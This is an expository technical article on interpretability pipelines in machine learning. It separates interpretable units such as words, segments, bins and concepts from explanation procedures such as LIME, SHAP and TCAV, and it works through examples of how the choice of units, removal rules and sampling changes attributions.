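# Separating interpretable representations from explanation procedures in machine learning

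## The parts of an interpretability pipeline

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what trained models do, such as which words led a text classifier to its output, which part of a photograph led to the label "boat", or which components inside a language model carry out a task. Most methods first re-describe the model's input or internal state in units that people can understand, such as words, image patches or named concepts. These units form the *interpretable representation*. The methods then apply an *explanation procedure* to the units, which produces importance scores, a rule, a circuit or a written description. The *pipeline* is the whole chain from model to explanation, including the data it uses and any step that grades the result.

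The division matters most when an explanation looks wrong. Suppose a bank analyst asks why a model turned down an applicant with a lot of debt, and the explanation gives debt a weight of zero. The model may in fact ignore debt. If it doesn't, the fault may be in the units of the explanation or in the procedure that computed their scores. These faults need different repairs, and the explanation alone does not show which one is needed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice for researchers who take neural networks apart. When a test refutes a hypothesis about what a component does, they must improve either the hypothesis or the way they divided the network.

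### Units, maps and procedures

The model is f and its input is x, and f(x) is a single number, such as the probability of one class. A representation needs a forward map, which turns x into a list of units x′. In the most common form, each entry is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original input becomes a list of ones. A representation usually also needs a map back, because an image classifier, for example, accepts images and not lists of ones and zeros. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the map back as hₓ, with a subscript because it depends on x. The map turns x′ back into x, and turns any other list z′ of ones and zeros into an altered version of x.

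*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives an example in which an image is divided into four segments. The function hₓ takes a list z′ with an entry of 0 or 1 for each segment, keeps the pixels of the segments marked 1, and paints the others black. There are 2⁴ = 16 such lists, so the combined function f(hₓ(z′)) has sixteen values. A procedure that works on these segments can use only those values, so it cannot recover any behaviour of f that does not affect them.

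The black paint in that example is a *removal rule*, the convention for what replaces a unit when someone switches it off. A text classifier will usually accept a sentence with a word missing, but Sokol and Flach (2024) point out in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that most image classifiers cannot accept a picture with a hole in it. Something has to fill the hole, and the choice of filling can bias the result. Sokol and Flach treat the rule as part of the representation, as in effect do Lundberg and Lee, who include it in hₓ. Keeping it separate is better for diagnosis, because one can then hold the segments fixed and change only the filling. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) did roughly this in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*. They kept the same kind of segments but filled them with noise, blur or altered contrast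 instead of the usual average colour of the segment. They also changed the measure of distance between images. Both changes affected how far the explanation of a clean photograph was from that of a distorted copy.

*Data sampling* is the choice of which altered inputs to try. With four segments, the pipeline can try every on/off combination, but fifty segments have about 10¹⁵, so it draws some at random and often gives more weight to those close to the original. *Scoring* is any step that grades the units or the explanation, for instance by measuring how well a simple imitation matches the model on the sampled inputs.

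The same notation applies to a model's internals. An activation vector a, the list of numbers that a layer produces, replaces x, and the rest of the network after that layer replaces f. But when a second network learns the units, the map back returns only an approximation of a. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one such network, and it rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

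### Earlier statements of the split

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines interpretation and explanation separately. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of. An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to a decision on a particular example. Pixels and words count as interpretable domains, but word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside a model) and undocumented input variables do not. When a network labels a picture "boat", the pixels are the domain and a heatmap over them is the explanation. The domain in this tutorial is mostly the model's input, and the tutorial focuses on procedures for scoring the features of that input.

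A year earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already loosened that tie. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time with a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input. They keep the model's own features apart from what they name the "interpretable representation". A classifier may run on word embeddings while its explanation speaks of the presence or absence of words. LIME then looks for the surrogate g that solves

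```
minimise over g in G:   L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)
```

where G is a family of simple models, πₓ gives more weight to samples near x, L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted samples, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In practice the algorithm switches off random subsets of the units, maps each on/off list back to a real input, runs f on it, and fits a linear model with at most K non-zero weights to the answers. Those weights are the explanation.

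Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that the two parts fail in different ways. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent image segments can express that, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A better surrogate would not help. If f is highly nonlinear even close to x, a sparse linear model may not approximate it well, even with suitable units. This second failure shows up as a poor fit on the sampled data, but a failure caused by unsuitable units may not.

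Researchers disagree about whether an explanation's size affects its interpretability. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) starts from an older definition of interpretability, the ability to explain in terms a human understands, and treats those terms as the basic units of explanations. By that definition, a very deep decision tree is interpretable as long as its inputs are. Ribeiro and colleagues disagree because they think hundreds of weights are too many for any user, however clear each unit is, and they use the term Ω to limit the number. Both positions fit the two-part scheme, because the survey's standard applies to the units and Ω applies to what the procedure builds from them.

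*bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"; Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest engineering version of this separation. It splits surrogate explainers into three modules: interpretable representation, data sampling and explanation generation. Henin and Le Métayer had already compared explainers by the last two, and bLIMEy added the first. One of its examples shows what goes wrong without the split. Laugel and colleagues had tried to improve LIME on tabular data by replacing its sampling step, but they ran LIME with number binning turned off, which removed the interpretable representation. Their comparison therefore did not isolate the sampler. *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022), a later set of teaching materials, has students evaluate each building block separately and then again after joining them.

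*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) divides the pipeline differently. It describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it studies (such as a prediction or the model's error over a dataset), and how it summarises each feature's influence. Any combination of these choices is possible, and the paper builds more than 60 new methods by mixing them. Unlike bLIMEy, this scheme treats the removal rule as a separate module, but it takes the units as given.

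Sharkey and colleagues similarly divide work on model internals into three steps: decomposing the model, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. These correspond to representation, explanation procedure and scoring. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) add that the decomposition determines what the other two steps can work on, so a researcher who starts with a bad one may describe every part correctly and still not explain the whole. They propose holding the model's behaviour fixed, varying the decomposition, and choosing the one that allows the shortest explanation above a set level of faithfulness (the match between the explanation and what the model computes).

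### Four kinds of pipeline side by side

The word "feature" has different meanings across these literatures. In work on tabular data, it means an input variable such as age. Inside a network, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it may mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit. A result about one kind of feature need not hold for another.

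The table covers surrogate explainers and three approaches that work inside the network. Concept methods start from a concept that a person has named. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) examines a version in which a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of inputs that show the concept from those of inputs that do not. The resulting direction, called a concept activation vector, represents the concept. SAE pipelines instead learn the units first and then have a language model describe them. Circuit discovery looks for the part of a network that carries out a task.

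| Part | Surrogate explainer (LIME) | Concept activation vectors | SAE descriptions | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it re-describes | One input | Activations at a layer | Activations at a layer | The network's computation on a task |
| Units | Words, image segments, binned numbers | Concepts that people have named | Learned features | Neurons, attention heads or SAE features |
| Map to the units | Word splitting, segmentation, binning | Direction from a linear classifier | SAE encoder | None for neurons and heads; SAE encoder for features |
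| Removal rule | Delete the word, grey out the segment | Usually none; a small step along the direction | None for the description; often zero in causal tests | Zero, an average, or the value from another input |
| Data | Random on/off versions of the input | Examples with and without the concept | Text on which the feature is active | Inputs for the task, often in contrasting pairs |
| Explanation procedure | Fit a sparse linear model | Measure how the class score responds to the step | An explainer model writes a description | Search for components with a large effect |
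| Explanation | A weight for each unit | A score for each concept | A phrase or sentence for each feature | A subgraph of the network |
| Scoring | Fit between surrogate and model | Comparison with directions from random examples | A scorer model predicts activity from the description | Test of whether the subgraph alone reproduces the behaviour |

For the last column, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, supply the formula. They sort the field by its units, which they call mediators, and separately by the methods that search over them. The usual measure of a unit z is its indirect effect:

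```
IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))
```

Here m is a measure of the output, z₁ is the value z takes when the model runs normally on x, and "do" means the researcher sets z to z₂. The choice of z₂ is again the removal rule.

The SAE column differs from the circuit column in that neither the SAE nor the feature description establishes that a feature affects the output. The SAE finds features from correlations in the activations, and the description states when a feature is active. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory, while a circuit may capture only a subset of the computation behind a behaviour. The two approaches can be combined by using SAE features as the nodes of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that this gives insights neither level offers alone. However, a circuit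 built this way depends on the SAE's choice of features, which the same paper notes is not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

### Shapley values

Many of the procedures in this field are *attribution methods*, which give each unit a number for its effect on the output. The best known uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the units in the set S are on. Start with everything off, switch the units on one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes. The credit can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. With n units in a set N, the value for unit i is

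```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. With two units there are only two orders, and each counts for one half.

The removal rule defines what "off" means. The simplest rule replaces an absent unit with a fixed baseline value, often zero. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the model's expected output given the units that are on. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and a base value sum to f(x). Second, units absent from the original input get zero. Third, if a change to the model does not reduce a unit's contribution for any setting of the other units, the unit's score does not fall. The theorem holds for a given map hₓ, so it selects a procedure only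 after someone has fixed the units and the removal rule. Those who take it as proof that SHAP gives *the* right explanation overlook this condition.

### One procedure, two sets of units

Take a model whose score is income minus debt, an applicant with income 5 and debt 3, and a baseline of zero. The score is 2. One analyst uses the units (income, debt). Another uses (net income, debt), where net income is income minus debt and so equals 2. Either description determines the other, so neither loses any information. To fill in v(S), each analyst has to construct the applicants that correspond to "on" and "off":

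| Units on | Applicant, in units (income, debt) | Score | Applicant, in units (net income, debt) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | income 0, debt 0 | 0 | income 0, debt 0 | 0 |
| First unit only | income 5, debt 0 | 5 | income 2, debt 0 | 2 |
| Debt only | income 0, debt 3 | −3 | income 3, debt 3 | 0 |
| Both | income 5, debt 3 | 2 | income 5, debt 3 | 2 |

In the first set of units, income adds 5 and debt subtracts 3 in either order, so the Shapley values are +5 and −3. In the second, net income adds 2 and debt adds nothing, so the values are +2 and 0. Both pairs sum to the score of 2, but debt lowers the applicant's score only in the first.

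This is the puzzling zero the analyst saw earlier, and the procedure computed it correctly. Removing the debt in the first units leaves income at 5, but removing it in the second holds net income at 2, which lowers income from 5 to 2. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off the debt would help needs the result from the first units, and the zero from the second will mislead them.

Some changes of units leave attributions unchanged. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists as a desirable property that the scale of a single feature should not matter, so a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Shapley values with a baseline satisfy this. Attributions can change, however, when a new unit combines old ones. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring. A lender may record late payments either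 as two counts, those under three months late and those over, or as a total and the count over three months. The model is a logistic regression that also uses income. For an applicant with 40 late payments, all over three months, and an income of 20, either the late-payment information or the income alone is enough to move the output from about 0 to about 1.

In the first coding, the short-delay count is zero and gets no credit, so the late-payment features together get half of the output and income gets the other half. In the second coding, the total, the long-delay count and income each suffice alone, so each gets a third. The late-payment share rises to two thirds, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Chen and colleagues show that computing Shapley values for whole groups removes this discrepancy. With all late-payment information as one player, late payments and income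 each get half in both codings. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's slopes on the path from baseline to input, also keeps the group's total the same when the recoding is linear. Its individual scores still depend on the coding, and for income minus debt they are the same +5 and −3, or +2 and 0.

The effect also appears with real data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained a classifier on US census survey records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one individual, SHAP ranked age first, with a weight of 0.99. They then sorted age into twelve equal intervals and represented everyone in an interval by its median age, leaving the classifier and SHAP unchanged. The weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, while both explanations still agreed with the model's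 prediction. Unlike the income example, this recoding discards information, which may account for part of the change. Either way, a lender suspected of age discrimination could choose its intervals to make age look unimportant without retraining the model, as Hwang and colleagues show.

### One set of units, two procedures

The opposite case needs only two inputs, each 0 or 1. Suppose the model computes x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and we explain its output at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. A simple procedure removes one input at a time and records the drop in output. Removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. Shapley values instead average each input's contribution over both orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each scores one half.

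If the model instead computes x₁ OR x₂, its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Removing either input doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1, so both score 0. In the Shapley calculation, the first input added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets one half.

| Model at (1, 1) | Remove one at a time | Shapley values | Both procedures, inputs merged into one unit |
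|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

In Covert and colleagues' terms, the removal rule and the model behaviour stay the same and only the summary technique differs. Neither technique is clearly wrong. Removal shows that AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one, but its scores add up to 2 or 0 when the output is 1. Shapley values add up correctly but give the two models identical explanations. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weight to all four on/off combinations also gives each input a weight of one half for both models. Its predictions are all off by a quarter, which at least lets the user see that the surrogate is too simple.

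Merging the inputs into a single unit, which is on at (1, 1) and off at (0, 0), makes the two procedures agree. Both now give that unit a score of 1, for AND and for OR. They agree only because merging removes the cases where they differed, in which one input is on and the other is off. But the explanation is now the same for AND and OR, so agreement between procedures is weak evidence that the units suit the question.

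One also can't get the merged score by adding up the separate scores afterwards. Montavon and colleagues recommend pooling pixel scores over regions when there are too many pixels to show, which is reasonable for methods that divide the output into shares. With one-at-a-time removal, however, the scores add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the merged unit scores 1 in both cases. Shapley scores add up to 1 here only because the two inputs make up the whole input. In the credit example, where income was outside the group, adding the late-payment scores gave one half or two thirds, depending on the coding.

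## Words, image segments and binned numbers as units

Changing the units can change the scores even when the procedure makes no mistake, so anyone building a surrogate explainer has to choose the units first. They then have to choose how to remove units, how to sample altered inputs, which surrogate to fit to the model's outputs, and how to interpret the surrogate's weights. LIME has a default for each of these four choices. Sokol and Flach observe that researchers tend to reuse such defaults without asking whether they suit the problem.

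In the list of ones and zeros that represents an input, the meaning of each entry depends on the type of data:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default units | Words, split at spaces | Superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour | Quartile bins for numbers, single values for categories |
| A one means | The word is in the sentence | The segment keeps its pixels | The value is in the same bin as the explained case |
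| A zero means | The word is gone | The segment's own mean colour covers it | The value is in any other bin |
| What the default assumes | Words act separately, and the model copes with a gap | Patches of similar colour match what the model uses, and the fill hides them | Bins made for the whole dataset suit one case, and all other bins are alike |

### Choosing the units

Splitting a sentence at its spaces loses word order. If "not" and "good" are separate units, a linear surrogate must give "not" a single weight, even though its effect depends on the next word. Sokol and Flach suggest grouping such words, so that "not good" becomes one unit with its own weight. Language models read tokens, which may be fragments of words. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) scores the tokens first and then combines the scores within each word. The combined score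 may not match the effect of removing the whole word, for the same reason that separate scores for AND and OR do not add up to the merged score.

For images, LIME relies on segmentation algorithms designed for photographs. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested these algorithms on scanned pages. They trained a classifier on 320,000 documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They kept the black fill, sampling scheme and linear surrogate the same while comparing three segmentations: the standard superpixel algorithms Quickshift and SLIC, and text boxes from character-recognition software. They scored the explanations by insertion, which uncovers a masked page in order of importance, and deletion, which masks the page in that order. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence.

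| Units | Agreement between repeated runs | Surrogate fit (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Telnoff and colleagues credit the improvement to units that respect the structure of a document. However, the plain grid gives the most repeatable explanations, even though it ignores the content of the page. The plain grid has only sixteen units, and agreement between runs falls steadily as the grid around the text boxes gets finer. The gain in stability therefore probably comes largely from having fewer weights to estimate. The insertion and deletion scores are better evidence for the text boxes, which do better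 than the plain grid on both.

In one case from the same study, the choice of units determined whether an analyst would find a fault. Many documents in the dataset carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier work had shown that classifiers lose accuracy when the codes are obscured. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15, LIME with SLIC ranked it in the top five segments only five times, and on the other ten the code's average rank was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to coarse segments, but some of these pages had at least 71 segments, so the cause seems to be where the boundaries fall. The comparison favours text boxes because it covers only pages where they ranked the code first.

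In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) compared Segment Anything, a large pretrained segmentation model, with four older algorithms. To control for the number of segments, they tuned the older algorithms to produce about as many as Segment Anything, 21 per image on average. They combined each of the five segmentation methods with each of four versions of LIME that differ in sampling and fitting. Covering the segments that the explanation highlighted changed the predicted class for 72 to 74 of 100 photographs with Segment Anything, and for 33 to 44 with the older algorithms. For any one segmentation method, switching between versions of LIME changed this count by at most two.

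Other measures favored Segment Anything less clearly. When only the highlighted segments remained, one of the older algorithms preserved the original class slightly more often. Segment Anything's explanations were also somewhat less compact, so part of its advantage may come from covering more of the picture. When Knab and colleagues had 87 people rate explanations of 20 images, Segment Anything averaged 4.16 out of 5, against 3.25 for the runner-up. These ratings show that people find whole objects easier to understand, which is a reason to use them as units, but they don't measure faithfulness.

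*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) found a similar result in a larger comparison, which ran over 300 pipelines on 1,000 photographs and three classifiers. The score is the model's average confidence as pixels are removed from least to most important, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the reverse order. Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 SLIC segments raised LIME's average score from 15.0 to 17.4 points and SHAP's from 14.6 to 17.5. With either segmentation, the scores of LIME, SHAP and two simpler averaging rules stayed within about a point of each other.

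For tables, Hwang and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on how SHAP responds to binning, and only the second isolates the effect of the representation. In the first, they also binned age in the training data and trained a new classifier each time. Age then moved by as many as 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people, but a classifier trained on binned ages is a different model and may use age differently.

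In the second set, they trained the classifier on the raw data, kept it fixed and changed only the explainer's input. Their formal statement of the method, however, has the classifier trained on the binned feature. An optimiser searched for bin edges that would lower age in the importance ranking while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal-width bins. Fidelity is the share of people whose SHAP values still add up to the predicted class. On the income data, the tuned bins mostly hid age better than equal-width bins did, with fidelity between 89% and 95%. For a classifier that predicts public health insurance, merging the Black and White categories reduced the importance of race to nearly zero, with 98% fidelity. An auditor who checks only that the scores reproduce the prediction would therefore miss the manipulation.

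### Choosing a removal rule

Anyone who uses words as units to explain a language model also has to choose a rule for removing them. Deleting a token shifts the positions of the others and requires splitting the text into tokens again, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in place and stops the model from attending to it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces the word with a special mask token, on the grounds that zeros and averages can feed the model artificial signals. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a padding token for words and a blur for image regions. These rules may give different results, and a mask token is neutral only if the model treats it as neutral.

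With images, the colour used to cover segments can determine the explanation. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and covered every segment but one. When they filled each covered segment with its own mean colour, which is LIME's default, the probability fell only to 77%. When they used black, it fell to 9%. In the 2024 journal version, which divides the picture into 11 segments, the probability falls from 84% to 78% with mean colours, 15% with black and 56% with a different random colour for each segment. Mean colours leave a blurred version of the picture, while random colours keep only the outlines of the segments, which in this picture follow the dog.

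When segments are replaced with their mean colour, the classifier's probabilities hardly change, so the surrogate can attribute little effect to any segment. Sokol and Flach apply this to the best-known LIME example, in which Ribeiro and colleagues found that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The mean colour of a patch of snow is off-white, so "removing" snow leaves something much like snow. They conclude that this casts doubt on the explanations in that study. But this flaw would make snow look less important than it is, and LIME still found it important, so the original finding may well be correct.

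The journal version also tests whether the dog example is typical. Sokol and Flach divided ImageNet photographs into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and covered a growing number of them using eleven colouring rules. For each number of covered segments, they drew 100 random patterns and measured the squared change in the probability of the original top class. Mean colour changed the prediction least, and the gap between it and the other rules widened as the segments got smaller, because a small patch tends to be nearly uniform already. The six fixed colours, from black to pink, had almost the same effect. Random colours that differed between segments changed the prediction slightly less than a single colour did.

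Sokol and Flach conclude that builders should avoid mean colour. The evidence that it hides too little is strong, but a bigger drop does not by itself show that a rule is better. A photograph with large black patches resembles nothing in the training data, so the fall to 9% may be due partly to hiding the dog and partly to the strangeness of the picture. A rule that works well on average may also work badly for a particular photograph. White did about as well as black overall, but Sokol and Flach note that it may hide little in a snowy scene.

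One response is to fill the removed segments with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tested this on a photograph of a band-aid. LIME ranked the band-aid first when LaMa, a network trained to complete damaged pictures, painted over the removed segments, but not under any of the eight flat-colour rules they tried. They also cropped each of 100 ImageNet photographs to its most important region and scored how small the crop was and how confidently the classifier still recognised it. The average score improved from −1.63 with mean colour to −1.82 with LaMa (lower is better). Explanations became slightly less repeatable, with agreement between runs falling from 0.89 to 0.85, and took about 12 seconds each instead of 4.

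Realistic fillings can restore what they are meant to remove. In one picture, LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from slivers left at the edge of the hole. Lindl and colleagues fixed this by widening every hole by a few pixels, but neighbouring segments then overlap, so changing the removal rule also changed the units. What LaMa paints in one segment also depends on which others are missing. More realistic fillings do not always score better on the cropping test. An older inpainting network produced pictures less like real photographs than mean colour did, by a standard measure of image quality, but scored marginally better than mean colour on the test.

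### Sampling around the case

The surrogate learns only from the on/off lists it is given. Pihlgren and Främling compared random lists, in which each segment is off half the time, with lists modelled on SHAP's default, which start with almost every segment on or almost every segment off. With 4,000 or 8,000 samples, SHAP's own scoring rule averaged 24.0 points on the random lists and 18.8 on the SHAP-style ones. At those sample sizes, that gap is much larger than any difference between scoring rules on the random lists. The scoring rule mattered more with 50 random samples, where the two averaging rules reached 16.0 and both LIME and SHAP reached 6.8. A linear surrogate for 49 segments has 50 numbers to estimate, so 50 samples give it no extra data to average over.

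For text and images, each list of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one altered input once the removal rule is fixed, but for tables it can correspond to many. A zero for "age 30 to 40" could mean 25 or 70, so the explainer picks another bin at random and then draws a value from it. Two runs can therefore produce different rows from the same list. Sokol and Flach suggest sampling whole rows in the original table and converting them to ones and zeros afterwards. This removes the randomness from the conversion, but the sampler then has to keep the rows close to the explained case.

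There is no neutral choice of how local a surrogate should be. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between complexity (the size of the surrogate), fidelity (how well it matches the model) and coverage (how large a region it describes). A small linear surrogate can match a curved decision boundary over a short stretch, but not everywhere. Shrinking the region therefore improves fidelity without adding complexity, but the explanation then applies to fewer cases.

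Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network that separates two crescent-shaped classes. They drew 2,000 points from a circle around one case, fitted a logistic regression, and repeated this for several radii. The first feature had a positive weight in the widest circle and a negative weight in the smaller ones. Someone who saw only one radius would conclude that the feature favours a class or counts against it, depending on the radius. They recommend looking at a range of radii and refitting on fresh samples at each, to see where the weights become stable.

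Existing methods centre the region in different places. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared six of them. LIME samples around the explained case to describe the model's behaviour near that case. A method by Laugel and colleagues samples around the nearest point that the model classifies differently, to describe what would have to change for another outcome. On census data, LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Such a conflict does not show that either method failed, because the two describe different aspects of the model's behaviour.

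### Fitting a linear surrogate to binned numbers

Suppose a table has one number x, and the only unit records whether x is in the same bin as the explained case. The surrogate is g(z) = b + w·z, where z is 1 inside the bin and 0 outside. It can make only two predictions, b outside and b + w inside. Least squares sets each of them to the average of the model's outputs in that group, so

```
w = (mean output inside the bin) − (mean output outside the bin)
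```

Let the model output 1 when x exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise, and let the bin run from 4 to 8. The samples inside are 4.5, 6, 7 and 7.5, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1 and a mean of 0.75. The weight then depends on which samples happen to lie outside:

| Samples outside the bin | Model outputs | Mean outside | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
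| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −0.25 |

The model, the bin and the samples inside it are the same in every row, but the explanation changes from "being in this range raises the output" to "it makes no difference" to "it lowers the output". LIME gives nearby samples more weight, which turns the averages into weighted averages but doesn't fix the problem.

The problem comes from the representation, which codes values below 4 and values above 8 as the same zero, although the model treats them in opposite ways. The linear weight is the difference between the bin and this mixture, but the explanation attributes it to the bin alone. A more flexible surrogate would not help, because with a single yes/no unit it would also have only two values to predict and would arrive at the same two means.

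Sokol and Flach derive the general result, and the case of two features shows the pattern. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of samples in which each unit is on. Let q₁ be the share with unit 2 on among the samples where unit 1 is on, and q₂ the reverse. The least-squares weights satisfy

```
mean output over all samples     =  b + p₁·w₁ + p₂·w₂
mean output where unit 1 is on   =  b +    w₁ + q₁·w₂
mean output where unit 2 is on   =  b + q₂·w₁ +    w₂
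```

The equations contain only averages and sample counts. The exact point where the model changes its answer therefore affects the explanation only through the averages, and bin edges that do not border the explained case have no effect. Sokol and Flach infer that using more than three bins per numeric feature brings little benefit, since one bin holds the case and the rest merge anyway. This also makes it possible to rig an explanation without changing the model or the bins, by adding samples where they shift the averages.

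### A decision tree that makes its own bins

Sokol and Flach propose replacing the fixed bins with a decision tree fitted to the model's predictions near the case. A tree splits the data at the values that best separate different outputs, so its splits serve as bin edges. The path from the top of the tree to the explained case forms a rule, and a neighbouring branch with another outcome shows what would have to change to get that outcome. In the example above, the model's answer changes between the samples 4.5 and 6 in all three rows of the table. A tree that splits halfway between them gives the rule "x above 5.25" in every row, whereas the linear weight took three different values.

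Sokol and Flach tested the bins separately from any explanation, on four public datasets, by measuring how uniform the outcomes are within each box the bins form. On Boston house prices, a tree needed 80 boxes to produce more uniform outcomes than quartile bins did with 441. On a diabetes dataset, it needed 224 against 428. This is unsurprising, because a tree's splits are chosen to make the boxes uniform, while quartiles are set without using the outcomes. The experiment used the datasets' true labels in place of a model's predictions, so it does not test whether tree-based explanations are more faithful to a particular model.

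Unlike LIME, the tree does not keep the units separate from the explanation. A single fit produces both, and new samples can change both. If the rule looks wrong, there is no earlier set of units to inspect. Sampling is still a separate step, and a builder can separate the units from the explanation by freezing the tree's splits after the fit. One can then run a second procedure on the resulting boxes or compare a second tree on them. Freezing the splits also lets someone check whether the units mean anything to a user. For example, a split at 5.25 may be exactly right for the model but match no category that a loan officer would recognise.

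### Reading the weights

A surrogate's weights describe the model only to the extent that the surrogate's output matches the model's. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (2026) therefore computes this fit for every image and takes it into account when interpreting each LIME map. This check takes little computation and would have helped in the binning example, where the surrogate accounts for a quarter of the variation in the first row and none in the second. In the document study, even the segmentation with the best fit left over 40% of the variation in the model's output unexplained.

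A good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one, because if the fill barely alters the picture, the predictions barely change, and a surrogate with weights near zero will have a small error while missing what the model relies on. It is safest to interpret a weight together with the comparison behind it. For a segment, a weight of 0.3 means that covering it in this colour, among these samples, lowers the probability by about 0.3. For the bin from 4 to 8, the weight of 0.5 is relative to a sample drawn mostly from below 4. Someone with x = 12 who takes that weight as advice to move into the bin could only do worse by following it.

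## Concepts extracted from activations and the scoring of their importance

Concept methods find their units in the activations of one of the network's layers, rather than dividing the input into words, segments or bins. This means "striped" can be a unit wherever the stripes appear in the picture. These methods first find the concepts and then score how much each matters to the output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that existing methods all follow these two steps, and introduced separate tests for each step.

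### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

The earliest of these methods uses concept activation vectors (CAVs). A linear classifier learns to separate a layer's activations for examples with a named concept from its activations for examples without it. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the examples with the concept. For "striped", *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a few dozen pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures.

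Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", responds to a small step in that direction. If h(a) is the class score as a function of the activations a, and v is the CAV, then

```
sensitivity of one image  =  ∇h(a) · v
TCAV score                =  share of the class's images with sensitivity above 0
```

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that, for nine in ten zebra pictures, moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the model's zebra score. TCAV doesn't measure the size of these increases, because it counts only the sign of each change.

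Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. A concept can fail this test because its vector is meaningless or because the class score doesn't respond consistently to a meaningful vector. Sorting pictures by their similarity to the CAV checks only the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar were pinstripes.

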